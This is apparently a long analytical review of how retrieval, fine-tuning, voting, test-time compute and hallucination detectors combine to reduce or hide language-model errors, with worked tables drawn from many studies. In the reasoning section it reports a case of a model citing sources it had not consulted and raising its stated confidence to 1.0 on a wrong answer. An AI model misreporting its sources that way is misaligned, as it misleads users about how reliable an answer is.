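N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, both in billions, and L₀ is a floor that neither can lower. With R billion tokens in the store, the law becomes

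L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × N^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR)

The terms after P(N, D) are the gain from retrieval. If δ and ζ were both zero, every model would gain the same amount. A positive δ means smaller models gain more, and a positive ζ means models with less training text per parameter gain more.

Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine sets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, δ is 0.47 and ζ is 0.16. A model one-tenth the size, with the same amount of training text per parameter, therefore gains about three times as much from retrieval. Ten times as much training text per parameter reduces the gain by 31%. On curves left out of the fitting, the law's average error was 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a law without the interaction. The improvement is small, but it appeared on all nine sets.

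Retrieval from a store with one token per model parameter typically achieved 91% of the largest gain the researchers measured, so a model with a billion parameters gained little from expanding its store beyond a billion tokens.

Singh and colleagues also calculated how much extra training would lower perplexity as much as retrieval did. When a model had seen fewer than about five training tokens per parameter, a token in the retrieval store replaced less than one token of training. Above that ratio, it replaced more than one. On Natural Questions, a stored token replaced 0.23 training tokens at one training token per parameter, 2.7 at ten and 14 at a hundred. This number can rise even when the benefit of retrieval doesn't, because further training achieves less and less. Storing a token and training on one also take different amounts of computation. At the largest scales tested, preparing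 the store took about 12 times as much computation as training the smallest model, and about a quarter as much as training the largest.

### Opposite conclusions from the same models

The pattern reverses when the measure is accuracy instead of perplexity. Singh and colleagues fitted the same law to error rates on the six multiple-choice sets, and both exponents were negative on all six, meaning that larger models and models with more training gained more from retrieval. On ARC-Challenge, ten times as much training text per parameter makes the improvement in accuracy about 6.6 times as large, although it makes the improvement in perplexity smaller.

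Perplexity depends only on the probability of the right answer, while accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose retrieval raises the probability of the right answer, "Pereira", from 0.1% to 1% in a small model that gives "Halvorsen" 5%. The right answer is now ten times as likely, but still less likely than the wrong one. In a larger model, a rise from 30% to 40% may be enough to make "Pereira" more likely than "Halvorsen". Singh and colleagues found support for this explanation in a third measure, which compares the probability of the right option with those of the others. Its exponents had the same signs as those for accuracy on five of the six sets.

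These invented results show how one experiment can suggest either conclusion:

| Model | Perplexity without retrieval | Perplexity with retrieval | Errors without retrieval | Errors with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, little training | 20 | 12 | 60% | 54% |
| Large, much training | 8 | 6 | 40% | 30% |

Retrieval lowers perplexity by 8 in the small model but only by 2 in the large one, so training and retrieval look like substitutes. Measured by error rate, they look complementary, because retrieval lowers the rate by 6 points in the small model (from 60% to 54%) and by 10 in the large one (from 40% to 30%). The large model's error rate with retrieval is (30 × 60) / (40 × 54), or 0.83, times what it would be if retrieval removed the same fraction of errors in both models.

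Error rates are a better guide than gains in percentage points, because those gains shrink even when the layers are independent. A gain that grows in percentage points is strong evidence that the layers are complementary, since it always puts the ratio below 1 if each layer also reduces errors by itself. The fitted curves therefore imply that training and retrieval are complementary on these six sets.

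The result may not extend to questions without answer options. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where the model has to produce the answer, error rates barely changed across the experiment, so the researchers could not fit the law to them. Part of the reversal may also be a floor effect, because the smallest models probably do little better than chance on difficult multiple-choice questions, with or without passages. The largest model had only 3 billion parameters, likely far fewer than a leading commercial model has.

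### Whether small models can use what they retrieve

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested more directly whether models can use retrieved passages. The main experiment gave four models, with 360 million to 7 billion parameters, 756 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each model answered without passages, with passages from an ordinary search, and with a first passage guaranteed to contain the text of the right answer.

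Pandey reports results separately for questions that each model could and couldn't answer alone. Combining the two groups gives these overall accuracies for the three larger models:

| Model | No passages | Ordinary search | Passage containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.6% | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.5% | 15.5% | 22.7% |

Ordinary search made every model worse. With the largest model, it corrected 8% of the answers the model had got wrong alone, but turned 51% of its correct answers wrong. The search collection covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and for five questions in six the top five passages didn't contain the answer. Even a passage guaranteed to contain the answer turned 42% of this model's correct answers wrong. Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge when the passages didn't help made little difference.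 In a smaller test, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.5% with that instruction and 19.5% with no passages at all.

We can apply the four-cell test by treating the change from the smallest to the largest model in the table as the training layer. The error rate is 91.0% for the smallest model alone, 81.5% for the largest model alone, 87.0% for the smallest with the guaranteed passage and 77.3% for the largest with the passage. The ratio is 0.99, so the two layers acted almost independently. With ordinary search they conflict, because the largest model makes more errors with retrieval than without it. Retrieval also increased the smallest model's errors, so the conflict doesn't come from combining it with a larger model.

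Pandey concludes that the main obstacle for small models is using the passages rather than finding them, but the experiment probably overstates this difficulty. Setiawan's models, which also included Qwen2.5-7B, did far better when all five passages were relevant evidence. Pandey's guaranteed passage only had to contain the answer text, so it could mention Denmark without stating that the Jutland Peninsula is there. About a quarter of the largest model's failures were refusals, some of which may have been reasonable.

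The scoring was also strict enough to mark "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" wrong because the expected answer was just "Canberra". Accepting such answers would raise the largest model's score from 14.6% to about 21% on questions it couldn't answer alone. Looser scoring and better passages could change the ratio in either direction.

### Training a model to ignore false passages

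If small models use passages badly, training might help. For *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) built 1,653 examples from legal documents, scientific papers, news and other sources. Each example has a question, a true passage that answers it, a false passage on the same subject written by GPT-4o, and an answer based only on the true passage. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the examples to give that answer when both passages were in the context.

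On about 165 test questions, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 98.2%, which means inaccurate answers fell from 38 to 3. GPT-4o judged the answers and marked one inaccurate if it contained details missing from the true passage, so an incomplete answer could still count as accurate.

Lee and colleagues didn't test either version of the model without passages, so two of the experiment's four cells are missing. The questions are about particular documents, so fine-tuning probably wouldn't help much without them. If both versions gave wrong answers equally often without passages, those two error rates would cancel out and the ratio would be 3/38, or 0.08. That would be very strong complementarity, but it depends on a guess about the missing cells.

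The method may also work less well on real documents. GPT-4o wrote all the false passages, so the model may have learned to recognise generated text, which wouldn't help with a genuine press release that is out of date. Every training example also contained exactly one true passage, so Finetune-RAG did not train for cases like Setiawan's misleading condition, where no passage supported the right answer and the model should have abstained.

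### Voting with stronger models

A better-trained model makes fewer errors of every kind, so voting over several samples has less left to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that such voting has become wasteful for this reason. In Loo's experiments, Gemini 2.5 models produced up to 20 solutions to each question, and a second model read them all and chose the most consistent answer.

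On HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points from 20 samples, or one question out of 250. On the mathematics set MATH-500, its accuracy rose until about ten samples and fell slightly after 15. Loo attributes the decline to wrong solutions that the second model failed to filter out, but a drop of a question or two could also be chance. On the same set, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, for about 15 times the cost.

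A gain of 1.6 points looks tiny beside an early result cited by Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*. There, voting over 40 samples raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Measured as a share of the errors, the comparison looks quite different:

| Test | One sample | Several samples | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
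| Early result on GSM8K, 40 samples | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, 15 samples | 98.0% | 99.6% | 1.6 | 80% |

Loo is right that the extra samples add few correct answers. But voting removed a larger share of the newer model's errors, so the small gain doesn't show that better training and voting fix the same errors. The two rows also aren't a controlled comparison of both models with and without voting, because they differ in their questions and numbers of samples, and Loo did not test a weaker, earlier model.

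Mehta did use the same questions for several models, but only 100 of them, from GSM8K:

| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 at five samples is statistically significant. The fall for Claude could easily be chance, though Mehta attributes it to overthinking. The reported score of 74.3% must also be wrong, because 100 problems can't produce it. A score of 78% is surprisingly low for leading models on grade-school arithmetic, so some of the apparent errors may be solutions cut off by the length limit or final answers that the scoring program misread.

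If the results are roughly right, accuracy on a single sample doesn't predict how much voting will help. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were equally accurate on a single sample, but voting raised accuracy for one and lowered it for the other. The models come from different companies and differ in far more than their amount of training, so this study can't show how training interacts with voting.

### Smaller models that do more work per question

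Developers can also spend less computation on training and more on each answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts both costs into one formula:

total computation = 6ND + 2Nk

The compute needed to draw a sample is proportional to the model's number of parameters, so a model one-eighth the size can draw eight samples with the compute the larger model uses for one. When a single compute budget covers both training and sampling, the paper finds that developers should train smaller models on much more text than they would if they counted only training compute. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), earlier studies had found that, with a fixed amount of compute for answering, a smaller model that generates more tokens can do better than a larger one that generates fewer.

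Two layers can substitute for each other in this way without overlapping. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson that doubling the training computation while halving the answering computation leaves performance unchanged. Performance would then depend only on the product of the two. Suppose each doubling of this product cuts errors by a fifth, and the error rate starts at 20%. Doubling either kind of computation lowers it to 16%, and doubling both lowers it to 12.8%. The ratio is 1, so the layers are independent.

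Extra attempts by a small model are a poor substitute for a larger model when the system can't tell which attempts are right. Suppose a small model answers 20% of attempts correctly and a large one 60%, and all questions are equally hard. Eight attempts by the small model include a right answer 83% of the time, so with a perfect check it does better than a single attempt by the large model. If the check accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, the small model's accuracy can't exceed 50%, below the large model's 60%, however many attempts it makes. The same kind of ceiling held back the weaker models in Stroebl and colleagues' coding tests. Extra attempts are also a poor substitute for facts that only the larger model has learned.

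*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model, where a reward score picks the best of several candidates. Drawing more candidates is a better use of computation than more training only if the score is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that open-ended tasks may favour a better base model because their answers are often hard to check. It also notes that a larger model may use extra attempts better, for example by producing more varied and promising candidates. In that case, a larger model and more computation at answering time would reinforce each other. None of these arguments includes the four error rates needed to show how often that happens.

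### Factuality tuning combined with DoLa

One experiment from 2023 does have all four cells. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained models to make fewer false claims, in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt, such as a request for a short biography.
2. Use GPT-3.5 to split each answer into separate claims, and have a smaller model check each claim against Wikipedia.
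3. Compare the answers to the same prompt in pairs, and prefer the one with the larger share of supported claims.
4. Fine-tune the model to make the preferred answers more likely than the others.

They then combined this factuality tuning with DoLa, the decoding method that favours tokens whose probability rises between earlier and later network layers. The experiment used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, biographies of 59 people, and six questions on each of 50 medical conditions. This table converts the published accuracies into error rates and applies the four-cell test:

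| Model and task | Neither | DoLa only | Tuning only | Both | Both if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 43.2% | 24.6% | 18.8% | 13.6% | 10.7% | 1.27 |
| Llama-1, medical | 37.0% | 42.4% | 29.3% | 23.3% | 33.6% | 0.69 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 29.9% | 30.4% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 10.7% | 1.26 |
| Llama-2, medical | 36.5% | 31.0% | 21.7% | 20.6% | 18.4% | 1.12 |

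Tian and colleagues found that adding DoLa to the tuned model helped in every case except Llama-2 biographies, and suggest that the two methods may work through complementary mechanisms. The ratios give less support to this, since only the Llama-1 medical result is complementary. The layers are substitutive in the first and last rows, and they conflict on Llama-2 biographies, where DoLa increased the tuned model's errors.

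In the medical rows, the error rate also includes claims that are true but irrelevant. Counting only false claims per answer changes the ratios but not any of the four classifications. The samples are small, and the published results have no error margins. The conflict depends on a difference of three percentage points across 59 biographies, and the one complementary result is just as uncertain. Both models are old and small by current standards.

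In the paper, factuality tuning also lowered the error rate on biographies for Llama-2-Chat, a version of Llama-2 already trained as a general chat assistant, from 25.2% to 16.9%. But Llama-2 tuned without the chat training had an error rate of only 10.5%, so by the same test, these two kinds of training conflict. The comparison is rough because the chat model also wrote longer biographies, with more correct claims and more false ones.

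### Same cause or different causes

These results roughly fit the rule that layers overlap when they address the same cause of error and reinforce each other when one supplies information and the other improves the model's ability to use it.

The first half of the rule follows partly from arithmetic. In the invented breakdown of 200 errors, 50 came from facts that the model's weights contained but that were lost in sampling. Suppose factuality tuning and DoLa each fix 40 of these and nothing else. Either one alone leaves 160 errors, and if they were independent, both together would leave 128. But the other 150 errors have different causes, so the pair must leave at least 150. The ratio is therefore at least 1.17, even if the two methods overlap as little as possible. In practice, both methods are meant to make a model state facts that its weights already contain, and their effects overlap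 in three of the four rows. The rule doesn't explain the Llama-1 medical result.

The second half consists of the 90 errors that came from facts the model never learned. If retrieval finds a good passage for each one but the model reads only half of the passages correctly, 45 errors remain. Training the model to read passages better fixes none of the 90 without retrieval, but with retrieval it leaves only nine. The ratio for this group is (9 × 90) / (90 × 45), or 0.2. The accuracy results of Singh and colleagues fit this pattern, and Finetune-RAG probably does too. Pandey's ratio of 0.99 does not, although flaws in the passages and scoring may have hidden an interaction.

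Two layers may draw on the same text and still fix different errors, so retrieval isn't necessarily redundant when a model has trained on the same documents. Singh and colleagues also built stores from documents in the models' training data. In models with 728 million parameters or more, these stores preserved 72% to 92% of the perplexity gain from retrieving unseen documents. Training had evidently not made all of that text available to the model when it answered, and retrieval made up some of the difference.

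## Why better models leave errors that are harder to detect

When a model improves, an unchanged detector can look worse. A smaller share of its flags point to real errors because there are fewer errors to flag. It may also catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, because better training tends to remove the ones that are easy to detect first.

### Fewer errors and more false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. This table shows its results on 1,000 answers from a weaker and a better model.

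| | 20% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Right answers flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 67% | 14% |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 4 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. A flag multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 8 (80/10). This raises the odds from 1:4 to 2:1 for the weaker model, but only from 1:49 to about 1:6 for the better model.

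With the better model, a tenth as many errors reach users. At three minutes per flag, reviewers' total time falls from 12 hours to less than six, but the time they spend per error found rises from 4.5 minutes to about 21. Six flags in seven are now false alarms, which may make reviewers less vigilant. To keep two-thirds of flags real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only 0.8% of right answers, down from 10%.

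If the system withholds flagged answers instead, it now loses six right answers for every error it blocks, whereas it used to lose one for every two errors. The developer might reasonably switch the detector off. Even with it off, only 20 errors would reach users, half as many as before.

A far better detector also gives mostly false warnings when errors are rare enough. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests whether judge models notice planted faults. If 5% of cases contained a fault, 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, but if only 1% did, 25% would be. These figures imply that the judge is about 33 times as likely to flag a faulty case as a sound one.

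Rare errors also make the detector harder to test. To collect 100 wrong answers, an engineer has to label about 500 answers from the weaker model and 5,000 from the better one. *The Verification Tax* (2026) finds that an audit's power to detect problems drops sharply when the test set is so small that it is expected to contain only about one error.

### Errors that a model repeats

The first table assumes that the detector still catches 80% of errors after the model improves. Suppose instead that 150 of the 200 wrong answers vary from sample to sample, and the detector misses 10% of these. The other 50 are the same in every sample, and it misses half of them. Before the model improves, the detector misses 15 + 25 = 40 errors, or 20%. If better training removes 140 of the varying errors and none of the repeated ones, the detector misses 1 + 25 = 26 of the remaining 60, or 43%. Wrong answers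 fall by 70%, but undetected ones fall by only 35%.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. When a model's greedy answer to a science or trivia question was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

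Larger models may make different mistakes from smaller ones even when the count is stable. A larger model may learn the right answer to some questions while becoming more confident in a wrong answer to others. The test also includes some errors that a model doesn't make every time, since a wrong answer with a 95% chance of appearing in each sample has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on models with 7 to 12 or 14 billion parameters, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two question sets, calculated from the published results.

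| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

As expected, semantic entropy does no better than chance (0.5) on self-consistent errors. Even the probe does worse on these than on other errors, so the activations behind them must look more like those behind right answers. Probes still score well above chance on perfectly consistent errors, so the conclusion in *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness" is too strong for probes.

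For the last row, Tan and colleagues gave the question and answer to a second model, trained another probe on its activations, and took a weighted average of the two scores. They expected this to help because models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, partly because the larger model often answers correctly.

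Adding a larger second model improved detection more. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on the model itself scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised this to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. Much of the gain may therefore come from using a more knowledgeable checker, which isn't possible when the model being checked is already the strongest available. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that leading judge models are more accurate than open ones on one benchmark but share more of their remaining errors, so leading models may also be less useful as checks on each other.

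Some evidence suggests that better models' errors are not harder to detect. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tests a detector that looks for inconsistencies about key facts, and the detector's scores stay roughly level across three sizes of Phi-3. On one question set, its area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.69 for the smallest model to 0.71 for the largest, while the share of hallucinated answers fell from 65% to 54%. A random detector's score on this measure is about equal to the share of hallucinated answers, so the detector's lead over chance grew from 0.04 to 0.17. But even the largest model hallucinated in at least half of its answers on every set, so the test can't show what happens when most of the easy errors are gone.

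### Mistakes in better solutions

A strong model's wrong solution can also be harder to recognise than a weak model's wrong solution to the same problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models write solutions and then judge one another's. They measured error detection only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the weaker models' failures on easy problems don't explain the results.

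Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong mathematics solutions but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all the judges caught a smaller share of errors from better models, in mathematics, factual knowledge and reasoning about texts. The trend persisted with different instructions and with a much larger judge. Judges trained to reason at length showed it too, although the share of errors they caught did not fall as low.

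Many weak solutions contain errors that are easy to spot. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. A judge can spot this contradiction without solving the problem. When a stronger model makes an error, it is more likely to have overlooked a case at the start and reasoned consistently from there.

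Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-4.1-mini check nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These surface errors were less common in solutions from stronger models. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) adds a reason why the remaining errors are hard to detect. Both people and models found omissions harder to spot than contradictions or invented facts, probably because an omission leaves no text to point to.

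The 17% figure may be so low partly because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family and had similar training. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced that answer itself. But Zhou and colleagues' trend also appeared with judges from other families, so similar training can't be the whole explanation.

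### Checking compared with solving

Results from *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a difficult mathematics benchmark, seem more encouraging. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling each step in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions and then checked their own work. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may therefore not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

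A model can be better at checking than at solving and still miss more than half of the errors. Across all the solutions, 58% of the steps were correct, so a judge that approved every step would be right 58% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 75% of all steps correctly, accepting 97.5% of the correct steps but catching only 44% of the wrong ones.

Pandit and colleagues' results also support part of Zhou and colleagues' finding. All three judges caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models at solving these problems. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were fully correct. The scoring may also have made Claude's errors easier to catch. Every step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, so noticing one early mistake can reveal many wrong steps.

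The two studies don't conflict, because Zhou and colleagues kept the judge the same and changed the model that wrote the solutions, whereas Pandit and colleagues compared each model's checking with its own solving. Pandit and colleagues' benchmark also gives grounds for optimism about better detectors. GPT-5 marked at least one step wrong in 94% of the flawed solutions, compared with 20% for GPT-4.1. But when asked for the first wrong step, GPT-5 identified it in only 63% of them.

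### Results from 2026

Newer models still accept many flawed proofs. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, gave them 888 proofs written by models and labelled by mathematicians:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 79% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 39% |
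| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% |

Models that were better at writing proofs were generally better at rejecting flawed ones, but Claude Opus 4.8, one of the best at writing proofs, rejected about the same share of flawed proofs as gpt-oss-120b, one of the worst. Rejection rates would probably be higher on ordinary proofs, because the researchers chose proofs on which a smaller judge gave conflicting verdicts.

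Some of these misses are avoidable. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that small open models accepted more flawed proofs than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models often repeated the faulty argument or filled a gap without reporting it. With a set of 12 specialised instructions, gpt-oss-120b found nearly all of 140 known errors, compared with 108 using the strictest single instruction. However, the researchers had tuned the set on those same errors, and some of the instructions led the model to reject many valid proofs. They also tested a second set, accepting a proof if it passed at least eight of 12 checks. This raised the average of the accuracy rates on valid and flawed proofs by up to 9.1 percentage points.

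These 2026 benchmarks mainly compare judges, so they are only indirect evidence that errors in stronger models' output are harder to detect. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) is closer to Tan and colleagues' subject. It finds that more self-consistent models tend to be more vulnerable to known mistakes, but does not establish that consistency predicts which mistakes a particular model will make.

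### When a better model leaves a system worse off

A model upgrade that only removes errors can't increase the number that go undetected, however hard the remaining ones are to catch. That number can rise only if the new model makes new errors or makes old ones in a more convincing form.

Zhou and colleagues' most striking figures illustrate how this could happen. Suppose the detector catches 68% of the old model's errors and 17% of the new one's, wrongly flags 10% of each model's correct answers, and withholds every answer it flags. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions at two possible error rates for the new model.

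| | Old model, 20% wrong | New model, 10% wrong | New model, 4% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 136 | 17 | 7 |
| Wrong answers that get through | 64 | 83 | 33 |
| Right answers that get through | 720 | 810 | 864 |

Halving the model's error rate increases the number of errors that reach users from 64 to 83. For at least 19 of these 83 errors, the old model either answered the question correctly or made a mistake that the detector caught. The new model's error rate has to fall below 7.7% for fewer errors to reach users than before.

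Users also get 90 more right answers from the new model at the 10% error rate, so the upgrade leaves them worse off only if an error does more than about 4.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be true in medicine, but probably not for trivia.

This case combines the catch rates for two very different models with invented error rates, so it shows that a reversal is possible, not that it is common. In one of Zhou and colleagues' own comparisons, checking the answers removed most of the better model's lead but did not reverse it. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B beat Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points without a check and by 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

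The new model's accuracy and the detector's old catch rate aren't enough to rule out a reversal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers used in training, finds that a verifier's errors change as the model improves, and recommends measuring the verifier on that model's outputs. For a system in use, this means labelling a sample of the answers that the detector let through before and after the upgrade.

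## How training and reasoning can weaken the signals detectors use

A change to a model can also make the same error harder to detect. Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as low token probability, samples that disagree, or activations that differ from those behind correct answers. If training or step-by-step reasoning makes the model more confident in a wrong answer, those signs become weaker, even if the model becomes more accurate overall.

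Suppose a model has learned the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and answers those correctly 90% of the time. On each of the other 300, it gives one particular wrong answer half the time, the right answer 10% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A detector draws five more samples and withholds the answer unless all five match it. The table shows two ways training might change the results. In one, the model gives its most common answer to every question almost every time, whether that answer is right or wrong (99% of the time on the 700 and 98% on the 300). In the other, only its answers to the 700 change.

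| | Before training | All answers more uniform | Only learned answers more uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 660 | 696 | 723 |
| Wrong answers | 340 | 304 | 277 |
| Right answers that pass the detector | 372 | 659 | 659 |
| Wrong answers that pass the detector | 5 | 266 | 5 |

Both changes improve accuracy and let more correct answers pass the detector. But when all answers become more uniform, 266 errors pass instead of five, because most of the model's errors are now self-consistent. The effect of training on a detector therefore depends on which answers become more uniform.

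### Where the uncertainty goes when a model reasons

Suppose a model is undecided about whether the director is Pereira or Halvorsen. If it answers at once, the name it picks might have a probability of only 60%, which a detector can treat as a warning. If it first writes a paragraph concluding that the director is Halvorsen, the answer only has to repeat that name, and its probability may be 99%. A detector that examines only the answer would miss the uncertainty, which occurred during the reasoning. Sampling the whole response several times would still reveal it, because some of the responses would name Pereira.

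*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by comparing direct answers with answers that followed step-by-step reasoning. The first experiment used multiple-choice questions and a detector based on the probabilities of the answer options. With a prompt to think step by step, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 80.8% to 91.6%, the entropy of the option probabilities fell by more than half, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.76. For a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.4% and AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.64.

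The main experiment covered eight detectors, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, three reasoning instructions, three sets of factual questions and one set of news summaries. The researchers also judged answers in two ways, by matching words and by similarity of meaning. This table counts how often reasoning lowered a detector's AUROC:

| Detector | What it measures | Comparisons in which AUROC fell |
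|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Certainty | The model's stated confidence | 42 of 54 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | The model's verdict on whether other samples support the answer | 68 of 96 |
| Sharpness | How concentrated the activations are | 68 of 96 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 64 of 96 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between samples | 56 of 96 |
| Hidden Score | Activations within one answer | 53 of 96 |
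| EigenScore | How much the activations vary between samples | 48 of 96 |
| Attention Score | How the model distributes attention over the text | 41 of 96 |

Cheng and colleagues report that detection performance fell in 440 of 768 settings, or 57%. The published results cover only 726 of those settings, which raises the share to 61%. Chance alone would produce a fall in about half, so the overall effect is real but uneven. Stated confidence got worse by the most. EigenScore improved about as often as it got worse, which fits the idea that complete new samples still reveal the uncertainty. The Attention Score improved more often than it fell, so the paper's conclusion that methods based on internal states are especially vulnerable doesn't hold for all of them.

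In one example, a model had to name the actor Walter Matthau's first film. When instructed to break the question into parts, it gave a wrong answer and cited sources it had not consulted, such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still produced the right film, *The Kentuckian*, in three of 15 attempts in one test and one of 20 in another.

The detectors in this study don't need training on labelled answers, so the results provide little evidence about probes, which do. For several detectors, the researchers also used the network layers that had performed best in earlier work without reasoning. Choosing the layers again for answers with reasoning might recover some of the loss.

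### Whether more errors reach the user

Fewer errors may get through even when reasoning lowers a detector's AUROC, because the model makes fewer errors in the first place. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B made about 192 errors per 1,000 questions when it answered directly and 84 when it reasoned first. More errors would get through with reasoning only if the share the detector missed rose by a factor of more than about 2.3.

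Cheng and colleagues don't give the share of errors caught at a fixed threshold, but we can estimate it. Suppose that the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, with their centres d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of right answers catches a share Φ(d − 1.28) of the errors. The table applies this to Llama-3.1-8B, with results per 1,000 questions. For TriviaQA and PopQA, which contain factual questions without answer options, it uses the labels based on matching words.

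| Questions and detector | Errors, direct | Errors, reasoning | AUROC | Undetected, direct | Undetected, reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, option probabilities | 192 | 84 | 0.80 → 0.76 | 103 | 51 | 1.14 |
| TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 206 | 184 | 0.82 → 0.78 | 101 | 106 | 1.18 |
| PopQA, stated confidence | 697 | 650 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 416 | 499 | 1.29 |
| PopQA, EigenScore | 697 | 650 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 484 | 429 | 0.95 |

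The last column gives the ratio from the four-cell test, with reasoning as one layer and the detector as the other. On MMLU, the two layers are mildly substitutive, but using both still halves the number of undetected errors. They conflict in the next two rows because reasoning removes few errors and the detector then misses a larger share of those that remain. They are slightly complementary when EigenScore is the detector on the same PopQA questions. Reasoning is therefore most likely to backfire on questions about isolated facts, where it adds little accuracy, and when the detector relies on the model's self-reported confidence.

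These estimates are rough, because real scores may not follow bell curves and the results depend heavily on how answers are labelled. If PopQA answers are labelled by similarity of meaning, reasoning raises accuracy from 49% to 65%, and the estimated number of errors that stated confidence misses falls slightly, from 276 to 267. The estimates also assume that an engineer resets the threshold after turning reasoning on. The old threshold would probably miss more errors, because reasoning tends to shift the scores of wrong answers towards those of right ones.

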